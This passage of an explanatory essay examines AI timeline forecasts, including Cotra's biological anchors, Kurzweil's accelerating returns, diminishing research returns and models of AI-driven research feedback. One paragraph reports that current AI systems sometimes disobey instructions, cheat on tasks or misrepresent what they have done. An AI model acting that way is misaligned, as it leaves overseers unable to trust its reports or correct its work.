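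If human-level AI comes first, it could quickly take over the tracing and much of the modelling. By the memo's estimate, a human emulation would still take about a year or more after that, or six months if almost everything worked the first time. Technicians would have to build thousands of microscopes, grow neurons for experiments and test the whole process on mice before they scanned a person. Meanwhile, the AI systems would have at least that long to work on their own successors.

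## How long does it take to design or train machine intelligence?

Neural networks, which people design and then train, now seem likely to reach human level before brain emulation does. The older plan was to write the program for a mind by hand. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, illustrates the difference with two tasks. A programmer can write exact instructions for finding the matching records in a database, and a computer can follow them quickly and with little computation. But it is hard to write exact instructions for telling a dog from a cat in a photo. Developers instead start with a neural network in a random state, show it a million labelled photos, and use a learning procedure to adjust its connections a little after each one. Training removes the need for such instructions, but it takes far more computation than programming.

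Programming a mind by hand requires new insights, and no one can measure how many remain to be found. A researcher in 1970 could not have known whether the field had 5 percent or 50 percent of the ideas it needed. Chalmers recalls that people who pioneered methods of making AI made a long series of optimistic predictions, each followed by disappointment, but he adds that many of the predictions were not obviously unreasonable at the time.

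Researchers can roughly estimate how much training a model needs, because scaling laws relate its performance to the computation used to train it. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* (2022) gives another reason to treat computation as the main constraint. Many of the network designs that succeeded in the 2010s were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had enough computation to train them.

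### Matching the brain's hardware

The first forecasters to base their estimates on computation left out training. They estimated how many operations per second the brain performs, then extended the trend in computer hardware to find the year it would reach that speed. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec put the brain at 10¹³ operations per second and expected a supercomputer to reach that speed by 2010. In a 1998 paper, Nick Bostrom estimated a range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷, which gave dates between 2004 and 2024. In 2001, Kurzweil estimated 2 × 10¹⁶ and expected a thousand dollars to buy that much computing power by about 2023.

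Supercomputers became fast enough. In 2012 the K computer ran at a thousand times Moravec's figure, and today's fastest machines exceed even Bostrom's highest figure. But fast hardware alone did not produce a mind, which fits Chalmers's 2010 view that the bottleneck was software.

The brain's speed is at best a guide to the hardware needed to run a finished mind. Training one takes much more computation. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, on the kind of computer that can run it would have taken tens to hundreds of years.

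Training turns part of Chalmers's software problem back into a hardware problem. Developers still have to invent the network and the learning procedure, but computers then do much of the remaining search. Forecasting a date on this basis requires estimating how much computation that search would take.

### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known attempt to estimate this is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, asked in which year a developer could afford to train a transformative AI (TAI) model. She defined a model as transformative if running many copies of it would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Such a model would probably have to be about as capable as a person.

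Her main estimate is for a neural network about as powerful as a brain:

1. The brain has up to 10¹⁵ synapses. If each fires about once a second and each firing is worth one FLOP, the brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOPS. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith considered anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible.
2. Artificial networks may be less efficient than brains, so she allowed ten times as much, or 10¹⁶ FLOP per "subjective second". That is the time in which a model handles as much information as a person does in one second.
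3. In existing networks, computation and the number of parameters grow roughly in step. Scaling them up gives about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, against about 10¹¹ in GPT-3.
4. A network with more parameters needs more examples to learn from, and each example costs more if it takes longer to show whether the network did well.

The total is

training FLOP = F × H × KPᵅ

where F is the FLOP per subjective second and P is the number of parameters. KPᵅ is the number of examples the network needs, with K and α estimated from theory and past machine learning experiments. H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds, roughly the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. A slot machine gives that feedback in a second, while a new company might take ten years.

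Cotra called the horizon, H, her biggest source of uncertainty. At the low end of her estimates, with a horizon of one second, the total is about 10³¹ FLOP, which implies 10¹⁵ examples. With a horizon of one day, the total would be 86,400 times as large, or nearly 10³⁶ FLOP.

There are arguments for both short and long horizons. A customer service model can learn much of its job from single replies, without waiting for the end of the call. Karnofsky similarly argues that a model that has learned to add a good next sentence might write a whole essay by repeating that step. But Cotra thought a transformative model might need abilities that natural selection tuned over generations lasting years, and that those abilities might not break down into short tasks. She therefore divided the neural network estimate into three ranges of H.

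She also considered three other ways of using biology as a guide:

- A human lifetime: a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOPS for the roughly 10⁹ seconds from birth to age 32 performs about 10²⁴ FLOP, only slightly more than GPT-3's training took. Cotra considered this far too low, partly because engineers' products are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. After adjustment her median was about 10²⁸.
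- The genome: evolution searched for compact genomes that build large brains, so perhaps a model needs only as many parameters as the genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10⁸. It would still need brain-like computing power and long horizons. Astral Codex Ten objects that a Japanese canopy plant has a genome fifty times as long as ours, and that much of the human genome has nothing to do with intelligence.
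- Evolution: about 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons, times 10²⁰ animals alive at once, times 10⁵ FLOPS for each, gives 10⁴¹ FLOP, close to the cheapest replay of evolution in Shulman and Bostrom's estimate.

The table gives the median for each anchor, assuming the methods of 2020, and the weight Cotra put on it.

| Anchor | Training computation (FLOP) | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
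| Neural network, horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

Summaries of the report differ slightly. Epoch AI's summary swaps the weights for the shortest and longest horizons, and Cotra's own medians for neural networks go up to 10³⁸. Neither difference matters much compared with a range of thirteen orders of magnitude.

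### From computation to dates

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a training run of 10³³ FLOP would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. Cotra expected three trends to make such a run affordable. The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, levelling off after a millionfold fall. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor. After 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1 percent of the largest country's GDP.

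Cotra combined the trends with the weighted anchors and estimated an 8 percent chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100. She rounded the median to 2050. More cautious assumptions moved it to 2090 and more aggressive ones to 2040, according to *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*.

The choice of anchor alone can move the date by decades. The next table starts from 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and assumes that effective computation grows at one of two constant rates. Effective computation is the number of operations adjusted for better algorithms, so if a new algorithm needs half the operations for the same result, each operation counts double. Cotra expected the slower rate, 3.6 times a year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). The faster rate, 10.7 times a year, comes from Epoch AI's later data and projections.

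| Anchor | Year reached at 3.6 times a year | At 10.7 times a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human lifetime | 2029 | 2025 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 2036 | 2029 |
| Genome | 2038 | 2030 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 2041 | 2031 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 2045 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

At the slower rate, switching from the lifetime anchor to the evolution anchor delays the date by 23 years. The spread is wider in Cotra's model, because her limits on spending, prices and algorithms slow later growth and so delay the latest dates the most. When Astral Codex Ten used somewhat different inputs in 2022, four of the six anchors gave dates between 2030 and 2070. The other two, long-horizon networks and evolution, probably gave no date this century.

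The growth rate matters about as much. At 10.7 times a year, all six anchors are reached within 12 years of each other, and even the evolution anchor is reached before 2040. If growth is fast enough and lasts, even a very large disagreement about how many FLOP a mind requires changes the arrival date by only about a decade.

### Why the median was too late

Cotra moved her own median to 2040 in 2022. Others changed her model or its inputs and got dates from 2030 to about 2090. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* used estimates of hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress that superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier contests, had made in a forecasting tournament. Their estimates moved the median from 2050 to about 2090. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the effect of AI speeding up its own development, which brought the median forward to 2043. In 2025 John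 Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's version and got 2030.

Cotra's largest error was about algorithmic progress, which accounts for roughly three quarters of the difference between the two growth rates, measured in orders of magnitude. She expected algorithms to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, but Epoch AI's figure is 200 percent, a tripling. She was fairly accurate about spending and the price of computation, so she largely foresaw the boom in data centres.

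Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a study of image recognition by Hernandez and Brown, who measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, a famous network from 2012. By 2019 the amount had fallen by a factor of 44, halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers cannot directly optimise a system that nobody has built yet.

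Her caution explains only part of the shortfall, because halving every 16 months is a gain of 68 percent a year, still far below 200 percent. Later research found that measured progress depends heavily on the task. Matching AlexNet had become easy, so few large efficiency gains were left, while the most advanced models still had plenty of room for improvement.

Marius Hobbhahn, who now leads the evaluation group Apollo Research, pointed out that Cotra's model also treated algorithmic progress and the fall in hardware prices as fixed numbers instead of ranges, which made its results look more certain than they were. Using ranges would have raised the chance of a very early date.

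### Is the brain a useful guide at all?

Yudkowsky rejected the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that knowing how much a brain uses is little help in estimating how much a machine needs. Astral Codex Ten illustrates the objection with a Victorian scientist who notices that the moon travels through space and concludes that people will have spaceships once they can build ships as big as the moon. Ships were getting bigger, but greater size would not have got them into space.

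He also expected new methods to make the calculation obsolete. He thought the computation needed for training lies between that used by evolution, which finds things by blind chance, and that used in a human childhood, when a capable mind learns as much as it can from its experience. Better methods would move AI towards the childhood end, so he thought Cotra's date was more likely to be too late than too early.

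He also complained about the answer itself. *Bio Anchors*, a repost of the 2022 review, discusses Platt's Law, a half-serious rule that people always predict that strong AI is about thirty years away. The 2020 report's median of around 2050 fits this rule suspiciously well. But that doesn't show where the calculation went wrong, and the main mistake turned out to be an ordinary one about a growth rate.

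According to Astral Codex Ten, no change of method by early 2026 had been large enough to break the trends Cotra relied on. The closest came in 2024, when developers found that models could do longer tasks if they used more computation on each problem while running. But Yudkowsky had also argued that either existing methods would succeed quickly or researchers would find better ones long before 2050. Existing methods do seem to be succeeding quickly, so he was right about the direction of Cotra's error, although the change of method he expected has not happened.

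The anchors themselves are harder to judge. With corrected growth rates, they give a forecast near 2030, which looks impressive now, but the highest and lowest anchors largely cancel out, and using only the middle one would have given nearly the same result. That could mean the weighting worked as intended, or that Cotra was lucky. Karnofsky makes the more modest defence that the anchors are better for bounding the date than for predicting a particular year.

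### Which anchors have training runs passed?

Leading developers rarely publish how much computation they use, so outsiders have to estimate the size of the largest training runs of 2026. The computation used, not counting improvements in algorithms, has grown by about 3.6 times a year. Starting from 10²³ FLOP in 2020, that rate gives about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026. Starting from Google's PaLM, which took 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022, it gives about 4 × 10²⁶.

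Cotra's anchors assume the methods of 2020, so a fair comparison also has to count better algorithms. If algorithmic improvements have tripled efficiency every year, today's largest training runs are equivalent to roughly 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2020 terms. That exceeds the lifetime anchor, even with Cotra's upward adjustment, but is about 500 times too small for the short-horizon neural network anchor. The genome, medium-horizon, long-horizon and evolution anchors are even further away.

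The models are more capable than this comparison suggests. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best systems complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days. In 2023 they could complete only tasks that take experts seconds. AI systems have found better solutions than experts to one research problem in AI safety, and in some situations they predict more accurately than experts which research ideas will work. In 2026 they also proved famous mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades.

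Software shows the same rapid change. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes success on very large software engineering (SWE) projects whose results are easy to check. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that year's progress in software engineering. Within about two months she found her forecasts much too conservative, as she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026).

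Models have therefore learned to do day-long work with far less computation than Cotra allowed even for training on short tasks. Either a useful model can be much smaller than a brain, or methods have improved in ways that the efficiency figures don't include. Both possibilities support the technical reviewers who, according to Karnofsky, thought Cotra had overestimated the computation needed to learn long tasks.

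Astral Codex Ten goes further and rules out the anchor for horizons of seconds, because models can already do tasks that take seconds and AI has not yet transformed the world. This confuses the length of a task with the time it takes to get feedback in training. A model may complete a day-long task after learning mostly from feedback that arrives within seconds, just as Karnofsky's essay writer works one sentence at a time. The anchor is also for a brain-sized network, which would take about 500 times as much effective computation to train as today's largest runs use.

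### What training has not yet automated

Current systems still make mistakes that require people to step in. Chan and colleagues report that these systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. Systems that score highly on tests also do not always make people more productive at work.

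AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines a milestone for software, the "Automated Coder", which is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. One of the project's forecasters put the median date at mid-2028.

The strongest results are in fields where a computer can check answers quickly. In mathematics and programming, developers can have a model attempt a problem many times and train it on the attempts that work. This also makes them less dependent on internet text, which, according to Chan and colleagues, is on course to grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace of progress after 2028. In biology, an experiment may take weeks and give an ambiguous result, so a model gets far fewer chances to learn.

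This is a practical case of Cotra's horizon problem. If skill at quickly checked tasks carries over to slower work, human-level AI may need little more computation than developers already use. If models have to learn the slower work directly, each training example takes more computation, and the medium-horizon anchor becomes the better guide. Developers would reach that anchor around 2031 at recent growth rates, compared with about 2041 at the rate Cotra expected from 2020 onwards.

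## Does technological progress keep accelerating, or do returns diminish?

Forecasts for trained AI depend heavily on how fast computers and algorithms improve. Kurzweil argues that the rate of improvement keeps rising, because people use each generation of technology to build the next. He calls this the law of accelerating returns. If it holds, human-level AI should arrive soon by any route that mainly needs computation, and progress after that should be faster still.

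### Kurzweil's evidence

Kurzweil's best data are about computers. For 49 calculators and computers of the twentieth century, he plotted how much computing speed a thousand dollars bought, adjusted for inflation. The amount doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. Meanwhile, engineers moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. But each time, a new technology took over and the overall trend continued.

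He explains the trend with two feedback loops. Better computers help engineers design better computers, which by itself gives exponential growth. People also spend more on computing as it becomes better value, which raises the growth rate. In the formula he fitted to his data, the doubling time falls below a year around 2015. He used this trend to forecast that a thousand dollars would buy the computing power of a brain by about 2023.

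Instead, the doubling time has lengthened to about two and a half years. The science writer Adam Becker (2025) puts a typical personal computer at about 10¹² operations per second, which is 20,000 times slower than Kurzweil's forecast. Graphics cards are much faster but still fall well short of the forecast. Kurzweil expected Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years, to end by 2019. He thought carbon nanotubes or another three-dimensional technology would then take over, but so far none has.

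Kurzweil's more modest claim, that exponential growth survives changes of method, has held up better. AI developers made up for slower progress in chips by spending more and finding better algorithms. Effective computation doubles about every three and a half months, according to Epoch AI's figures. But some of that growth comes from larger budgets, which can't grow faster than the economy for long.

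Kurzweil also claims that acceleration began long before computers. The first cells took billions of years to evolve, major changes in the Cambrian period took tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands. Becker suspects that this pattern appears because people remember the recent past in more detail. If a historian lists one event each from 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago, the gaps between them are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, so history seems to accelerate towards the present, whichever century the historian lives in. Becker notes that Kurzweil's list leaves out developments that don't fit the pattern, including gunpowder, Newton's physics and the railway.

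According to Fisher and Severini, the historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904 from the growth of coal mining, and later expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

### The population curve that reached infinity in 2026

Von Foerster's hyperbola for world population is a better test of accelerating growth, because it has a measurable quantity and a date. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted it to 24 population estimates from the time of Christ to 1958:

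N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)⁰·⁹⁹

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The typical error was only about 7 percent. They calculated that Charlemagne could have used the same method to predict the date of infinity to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

Von Foerster and colleagues also had a reason to expect this shape, since people can communicate and cooperate. They supposed that a larger population would therefore be better at overcoming natural hazards and would grow faster, whereas in most species crowding slows growth because animals compete for food. The feedback loop they proposed resembles the one in Good's argument, with people in place of machines.

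The date, 13 November 2026, passed with roughly eight billion people alive. The table compares the annual growth rate that the formula implies with the actual rates Becker gives.

| Year | Growth on the curve | Actual growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1963 | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| 1973 | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| 2023 | 26% | 0.9% |

Population growth peaked in 1963, three years after the paper came out. But Willms reports in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the total population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, so anyone who watched only the total would have missed the slowdown for three decades.

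The feedback stopped even though food had not run out. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, attributes the slowdown mainly to rising living standards, which gave people things they would rather do than have more children. The loop broke at the link between wealth and technology on one side and faster population growth on the other. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, suggests that AI could repair it by turning money into researchers. An AI company can run more copies of a model without waiting for anyone to be born or grow up. The failure of von Foerster's forecast shows that a feedback loop can work for two thousand years and then stop, but not that a loop based on AI would break at the same link.

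### Does every exponential become an S-curve?

Modis, a physicist and forecaster, sees population as one case of a general rule. He argues that natural growth never stays exponential, and that what looks exponential is the early part of an S-curve. The simplest S-curve is

X = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))

where M is the ceiling, t₀ is the time at which growth reaches half of it, and a sets the steepness. When the S-curve has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, the matching exponential is higher by p/(1 − p). It is only 1 percent higher when the S-curve is at 1 percent of its ceiling, 15 percent higher at 13 percent, and twice as high at the halfway point. Early data therefore say very little about where the ceiling is.

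Modis tries to get around this with a rule of thumb. By his rule, a process that has completed less than about a tenth of its growth is still too fragile to have much effect on society. If computing already has a large effect, it must be past that stage, and he estimates that it can grow no more than about fourteenfold from here. For transistors, he expected less than an eightfold increase over the processors of around 2012, which had about three billion. By 2022, according to Thorstad, the best circuits had 114 billion, nearly forty times as many. There is presumably a ceiling, since a transistor can't be smaller than an atom, but Modis put it much too low.

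The choice of data can change the estimated ceiling even more. Modis fitted an S-curve to world population since the time of Christ and got a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people, around the year 2700. The curve he fitted to population from 1900 to 2009 is already flattening.

Becker has a better answer to Kurzweil's claim that new S-curves will always replace old ones. A series of small S-curves can form a large one, which also levels off. His example is the top speed of human travel. Trains overtook horses in the 1830s, then cars, aeroplanes and rockets took over in turn, and the record rose exponentially. In May 1969 the crew of Apollo 10 reached 24,816 miles per hour, a record that stood for more than half a century. Nobody found a successor to the rocket that made higher speeds affordable. Past changes of technology are evidence that engineers often find a replacement in time, but not that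 they always will.

Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, recounts that some of the evidence for acceleration in Kurzweil's 2005 book comes from Modis's own list of 28 milestones in the history of the universe. Modis treats all the milestones as equally important, and defines importance as the complexity a milestone adds multiplied by the time until the next one. Shorter gaps therefore mean larger jumps in complexity. He fitted both an exponential curve and an S-curve to these jumps, and each gives dates for future milestones.

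Modis dates the internet to 1995. After that, the exponential curve implied new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, while the S-curve put the next one around 2033. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis reports that none of the three milestones on the exponential curve appeared. But in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) now counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the internet. It came 28 years after the internet, compared with 13 on the exponential curve and 38 on the S-curve, so neither forecast did well. His revised S-curve has complexity at its peak now and the next milestone around 2050 to 2052. That date depends on a subjective list of events, including 25 that ChatGPT supplied, and on counting all recent AI as a single event.

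### Are good ideas getting harder to find?

Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that machine intelligence will keep accelerating. Such growth would be extraordinary, so the claim that it will happen needs very strong evidence. Good ideas also become harder to find, a single bottleneck can slow the whole process, physical limits constrain growth, and intelligence rises more slowly than the computing power behind it.

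It is reasonable to demand strong evidence, but how strong it should be depends on the kind of growth. Long exponential growth has happened in technology before, as when transistor counts grew exponentially by a factor of about 33 million in fifty years. Faster-than-exponential growth has much less precedent. Von Foerster's hyperbola described two thousand years of world population growth, but the population grew less than thirtyfold in that time. In a model by Nick Bostrom that Thorstad criticises, intelligence grows a thousandfold in under 18 months.

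The best evidence against acceleration is that new ideas are getting harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Stricter safety rules probably explain part of the fall, but farming shows a similar pattern. From 1971 to 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 percent, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent, so each dollar bought about half as much growth.

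Even Moore's law, the usual example of accelerating technology, fits this pattern. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues examined the period from 1971 to 2014, when the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. According to Becker, keeping up that pace took eighteen times as much research effort at the end as at the start, so research productivity, measured as growth per unit of research effort, fell eighteenfold. Across the American economy, Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity halves about every 13 years.

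These figures refute the idea that progress speeds up by itself while research effort stays the same. They do not rule out acceleration, because the growth rate depends on both effort and productivity:

growth rate = research effort × productivity of that effort

In the chip industry, research effort rose eighteenfold while research productivity fell eighteenfold, so chips kept improving at about the same rate. If effort had risen 180-fold by the time chips reached the same level, they would have been improving ten times as fast, provided the extra researchers did not duplicate one another's work. The number of human researchers can't grow that quickly for long, because they need years of training and the population is limited. The number of AI researchers might, because developers can copy them and each improvement can let the same computers run more of them.

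Thorstad replies that handing research over to machines cannot prevent diminishing returns, because the problems get harder. He is right, but the argument for acceleration doesn't depend on preventing them. The equation for AI research that Li and colleagues use already includes ideas getting harder to find. Under that equation, progress still accelerates if the growing supply of AI labour more than makes up for the added difficulty.

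The Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves made a related objection in 2011, which Walsh quotes. They argued that a "complexity brake" slows progress towards understanding the mind, because scientists need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories the deeper they go. This mainly affects hand-written programs and brain emulation, since developers have trained very capable systems without first understanding cognition. Thorstad also grants that machines are good at maintaining large stocks of knowledge, one of the tasks that slows human researchers down.

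### Bottlenecks and physical limits

A bottleneck can limit progress even if researchers have plenty of ideas. If the steps that take up nine tenths of an algorithm's running time became instantaneous, and the rest did not change, the algorithm would run only ten times as fast. The same arithmetic applies to research that AI has partly automated. If people still have to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, research can speed up at most tenfold. If they have to do only a hundredth, the limit is a hundredfold. Bottlenecks are therefore strong evidence against a sudden jump at the first signs of automation, but they matter less as machines take over the remaining tasks.

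Some bottlenecks are physical. Packing more transistors into a chip makes it harder to cool, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Tsu-Jae King Liu, an engineer who co-invented a leading type of transistor, told Becker that the cost per transistor has risen in the most recent generations. Companies are now stacking transistors and chips, which increases the total number of transistors but cannot sustain exponential growth for long.

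Kurzweil does not expect the ultimate limits of matter and energy to constrain progress this century. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) likewise replies to Walsh that such limits exist but may be too far away to prevent an intelligence explosion. Neither addresses the costs and delays that engineers face long before they reach those limits. These hinder improvements to chips more than improvements to software, which do not require smaller transistors.

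### Does more computing buy less and less?

Thorstad's last reason is that exponential growth in computing power has usually produced only steady, linear gains in performance. He cites a survey that found this in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and the modelling of oil reservoirs. The computer scientist Ed Felten had used chess to question Good's argument in a 2018 post for Princeton CITP, the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. If designing machines is like playing chess, the rate of improvement grows only with the logarithm of intelligence:

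dI/dt = k log I

A machine a million times as intelligent as the starting point would then improve only twice as fast as one a thousand times as intelligent. Intelligence would grow only slightly faster than linearly, with no explosion. Felten finds this kind of diminishing return very plausible for machine design but says nobody can know for sure.

But Ord points out that chess ratings are logarithmic, so the odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially. Applying Felten's equation would require knowing whether success at designing AI depends on something like the rating or something like the odds.

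Thorstad invites his opponents to name a plausible measure of performance that grows exponentially. The length of tasks that AI can complete is now a good candidate. For AI research tasks, it has risen from seconds to hours or days since 2023. A rise from 30 seconds to eight hours, for example, is almost a thousandfold. At Epoch AI's rate, effective computation grew about 1,200-fold over three years, so task length has grown roughly in proportion to computation. But a task that takes a thousand times as long does not necessarily require a thousand times as much intelligence.

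The technology writer Ramez Naam is more pessimistic. He calculates that if the difficulty of designing an intelligence rises with the square of its level, a designer twice as intelligent as the original human team could produce an intelligence only √2, or about 1.4, times the team's level, which is 70 percent of the designer's own. The essayist Gwern objects in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that the designer could match its own level by copying itself. It could also use more computing power, whereas Naam's calculation assumes fixed resources.

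Gwern also rejects the broader argument that hard computational problems would keep AI from gaining much of an advantage over people. Problems that are intractable in the worst case, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities, are often manageable in practice. Researchers have found a route through 1,904,711 places that is within 0.05 percent of the shortest possible. A small advantage can also add up over repeated contests. Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating was 2882, and the program Komodo was rated about 3358 in 2016. If no games were drawn, Komodo would win about 94 percent of single games against him but 99.8 percent of five-game matches.

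Gwern makes the same point on a larger scale by comparing humans with cats. Humans have about 113 times as many neurons, and each extra neuron probably added less than the one before, but the difference was enough for humans to take over the planet. This is a good reason to expect that machines somewhat more capable than people could have enormous effects, but it is not evidence that their intelligence would rise quickly. Gwern explicitly denies that a singularity requires endless improvement.

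### Walsh's objections and Yampolskiy's replies

Walsh raises several of the same objections and adds some about self-improvement. He asks why human intelligence should be the point at which improvement takes off. The usual answer is that people are the first animals able to design intelligent machines, but Walsh points out that this assumes, without showing, that people are intelligent enough to start the process. Yampolskiy replies that, according to the theory of computation, a person with unlimited time and paper could compute anything a computer can. That may make the human level special in principle, but it doesn't show how quickly people or machines can design better machines.

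On diminishing returns, Yampolskiy observes that gains can shrink forever without reaching a ceiling. The series

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …

eventually exceeds any number. This answers Walsh's example of a system that never doubles its intelligence, but only by showing that a ceiling is not certain. The series takes 12,367 terms to pass 10, which at three months per term would be about 3,000 years. It would take more than 10⁴³ terms to pass 100. An improvement process like this has no limit, but it is far too slow for a singularity unless the rounds also become much shorter. Yampolskiy adds that better systems might make more valuable discoveries, in which case the gains would not have to shrink at all.

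Walsh distinguishes doing a task well from improving one's ability to do it, and considers this one of his strongest objections. People find it much easier to learn a particular skill than to become better at learning in general. When he wrote in 2016, neural networks had become much better at recognising speech and images, but this had not helped them improve their own training methods. Human researchers had improved those methods, slowly and with difficulty.

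Yampolskiy concedes that this is probably Walsh's strongest objection, but replies that a machine better than people in every field would also be better at AI research. That is true by definition, but such a machine still might not find large improvements. The evidence from 2016 is now out of date, because AlphaEvolve already helps a little in training the models it runs on. Skill at tasks has therefore begun to carry over to improving AI itself, which Walsh saw no reason to expect.

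## When does feedback run away, and when does it fade?

Once AI systems help to improve AI, each advance adds to the labour available for research but also uses up one of the easier discoveries. Feedback runs away if the first effect is larger and fades if the second is.

### A first model

The simplest model leaves out the second effect. It is Ord's simplified version of the speed explosion in Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). In it, AI systems do all the work of making computers faster, and each doubling of speed halves the wait for the next, so intervals of 2, 1, 1/2, … years add up to four years.

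This assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. Suppose instead that each takes f times as much work as the last. The researchers still run twice as fast each time, so each interval is f/2 times as long as the one before:

| Work per doubling, compared with the last (f) | First four doublings (years) | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | Infinite after 4 years |
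| 1.5 times | 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 | Infinite after 8 years |
| 2 times | 2, 2, 2, 2 | Steady exponential growth |
| 2.5 times | 2, 2.5, 3.1, 3.9 | Ever slower growth |

Acceleration can therefore continue even as ideas get harder to find, as long as the work per doubling grows more slowly than the workforce. In the chip industry, the research effort behind each doubling rose eighteenfold over about 21 doublings, so f was only about 1.15. But chips also need factories, and faster researchers would not halve the time it takes to build one.

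The 1985 paper itself has a slightly richer model, in which people keep working and the AI workforce grows as somebody pays for it:

dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = ac

Here c is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, with the human part counted as 1. The variable x is the computing power a dollar buys, which starts at 1, and R is the rate of spending on AI. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community. The constant a makes x double every four years if people work alone.

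In this model c always reaches infinity, after about 4.5 years if R is 1, 11 years if R is 0.1 and 21 years if R is 0.01. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from falling prices. Solomonoff admitted that "infinity is a bit high" and took this to mean that the equations stop working near that date. He still thought the research community would very likely grow a hundredfold within the 11 years. He considered the weakest assumption to be that computing would keep getting cheaper exponentially, since this had always depended on radically new technologies.

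### The research equation

Recent models allow for both effects of an advance. They use an equation from growth economics, which Chan and colleagues apply to AI research:

dA/dt = c × A^(1 − β) × E^λ

- A is the quality of AI software. It should cover both efficiency (doing the same task with less computation) and capability (doing new tasks), although nobody knows how to weigh one against the other.
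- E is effective research labour, the number of researchers adjusted for how good and how fast they are.
- λ (lambda) says how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If they duplicate one another's work, λ is below 1.
- β (beta) says how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.
- c is a constant that sets the overall pace.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which makes the two effects easier to see:

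growth rate = c × E^λ / A^β

The growth rate is labour divided by difficulty. With a fixed number of researchers, it falls as the software's quality, A, rises. If β is 1, the growth rate halves every time A doubles.

Full automation changes this, because A then determines E. If better software halves the computation that an AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many researchers, so E is proportional to A (E = kA). Chan and colleagues assume the same for improvements in capability, but the assumption is less secure there because nobody knows how many ordinary researchers one better researcher is worth. Ord points out that the first case describes an explosion of labour, not of intelligence. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

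Putting kA in place of E gives

growth rate = c × k^λ × A^(λ − β)

Everything now depends on whether λ is larger than β. The usual way to express this is the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort:

- If r is above 1, the growth rate rises as software improves, and A reaches infinity at a finite date.
- If r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and growth stays exponential.
- If r is below 1, the growth rate falls.

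In the table above λ is 1 and f equals 2^β, so doubling the work each time corresponds to an r of 1.

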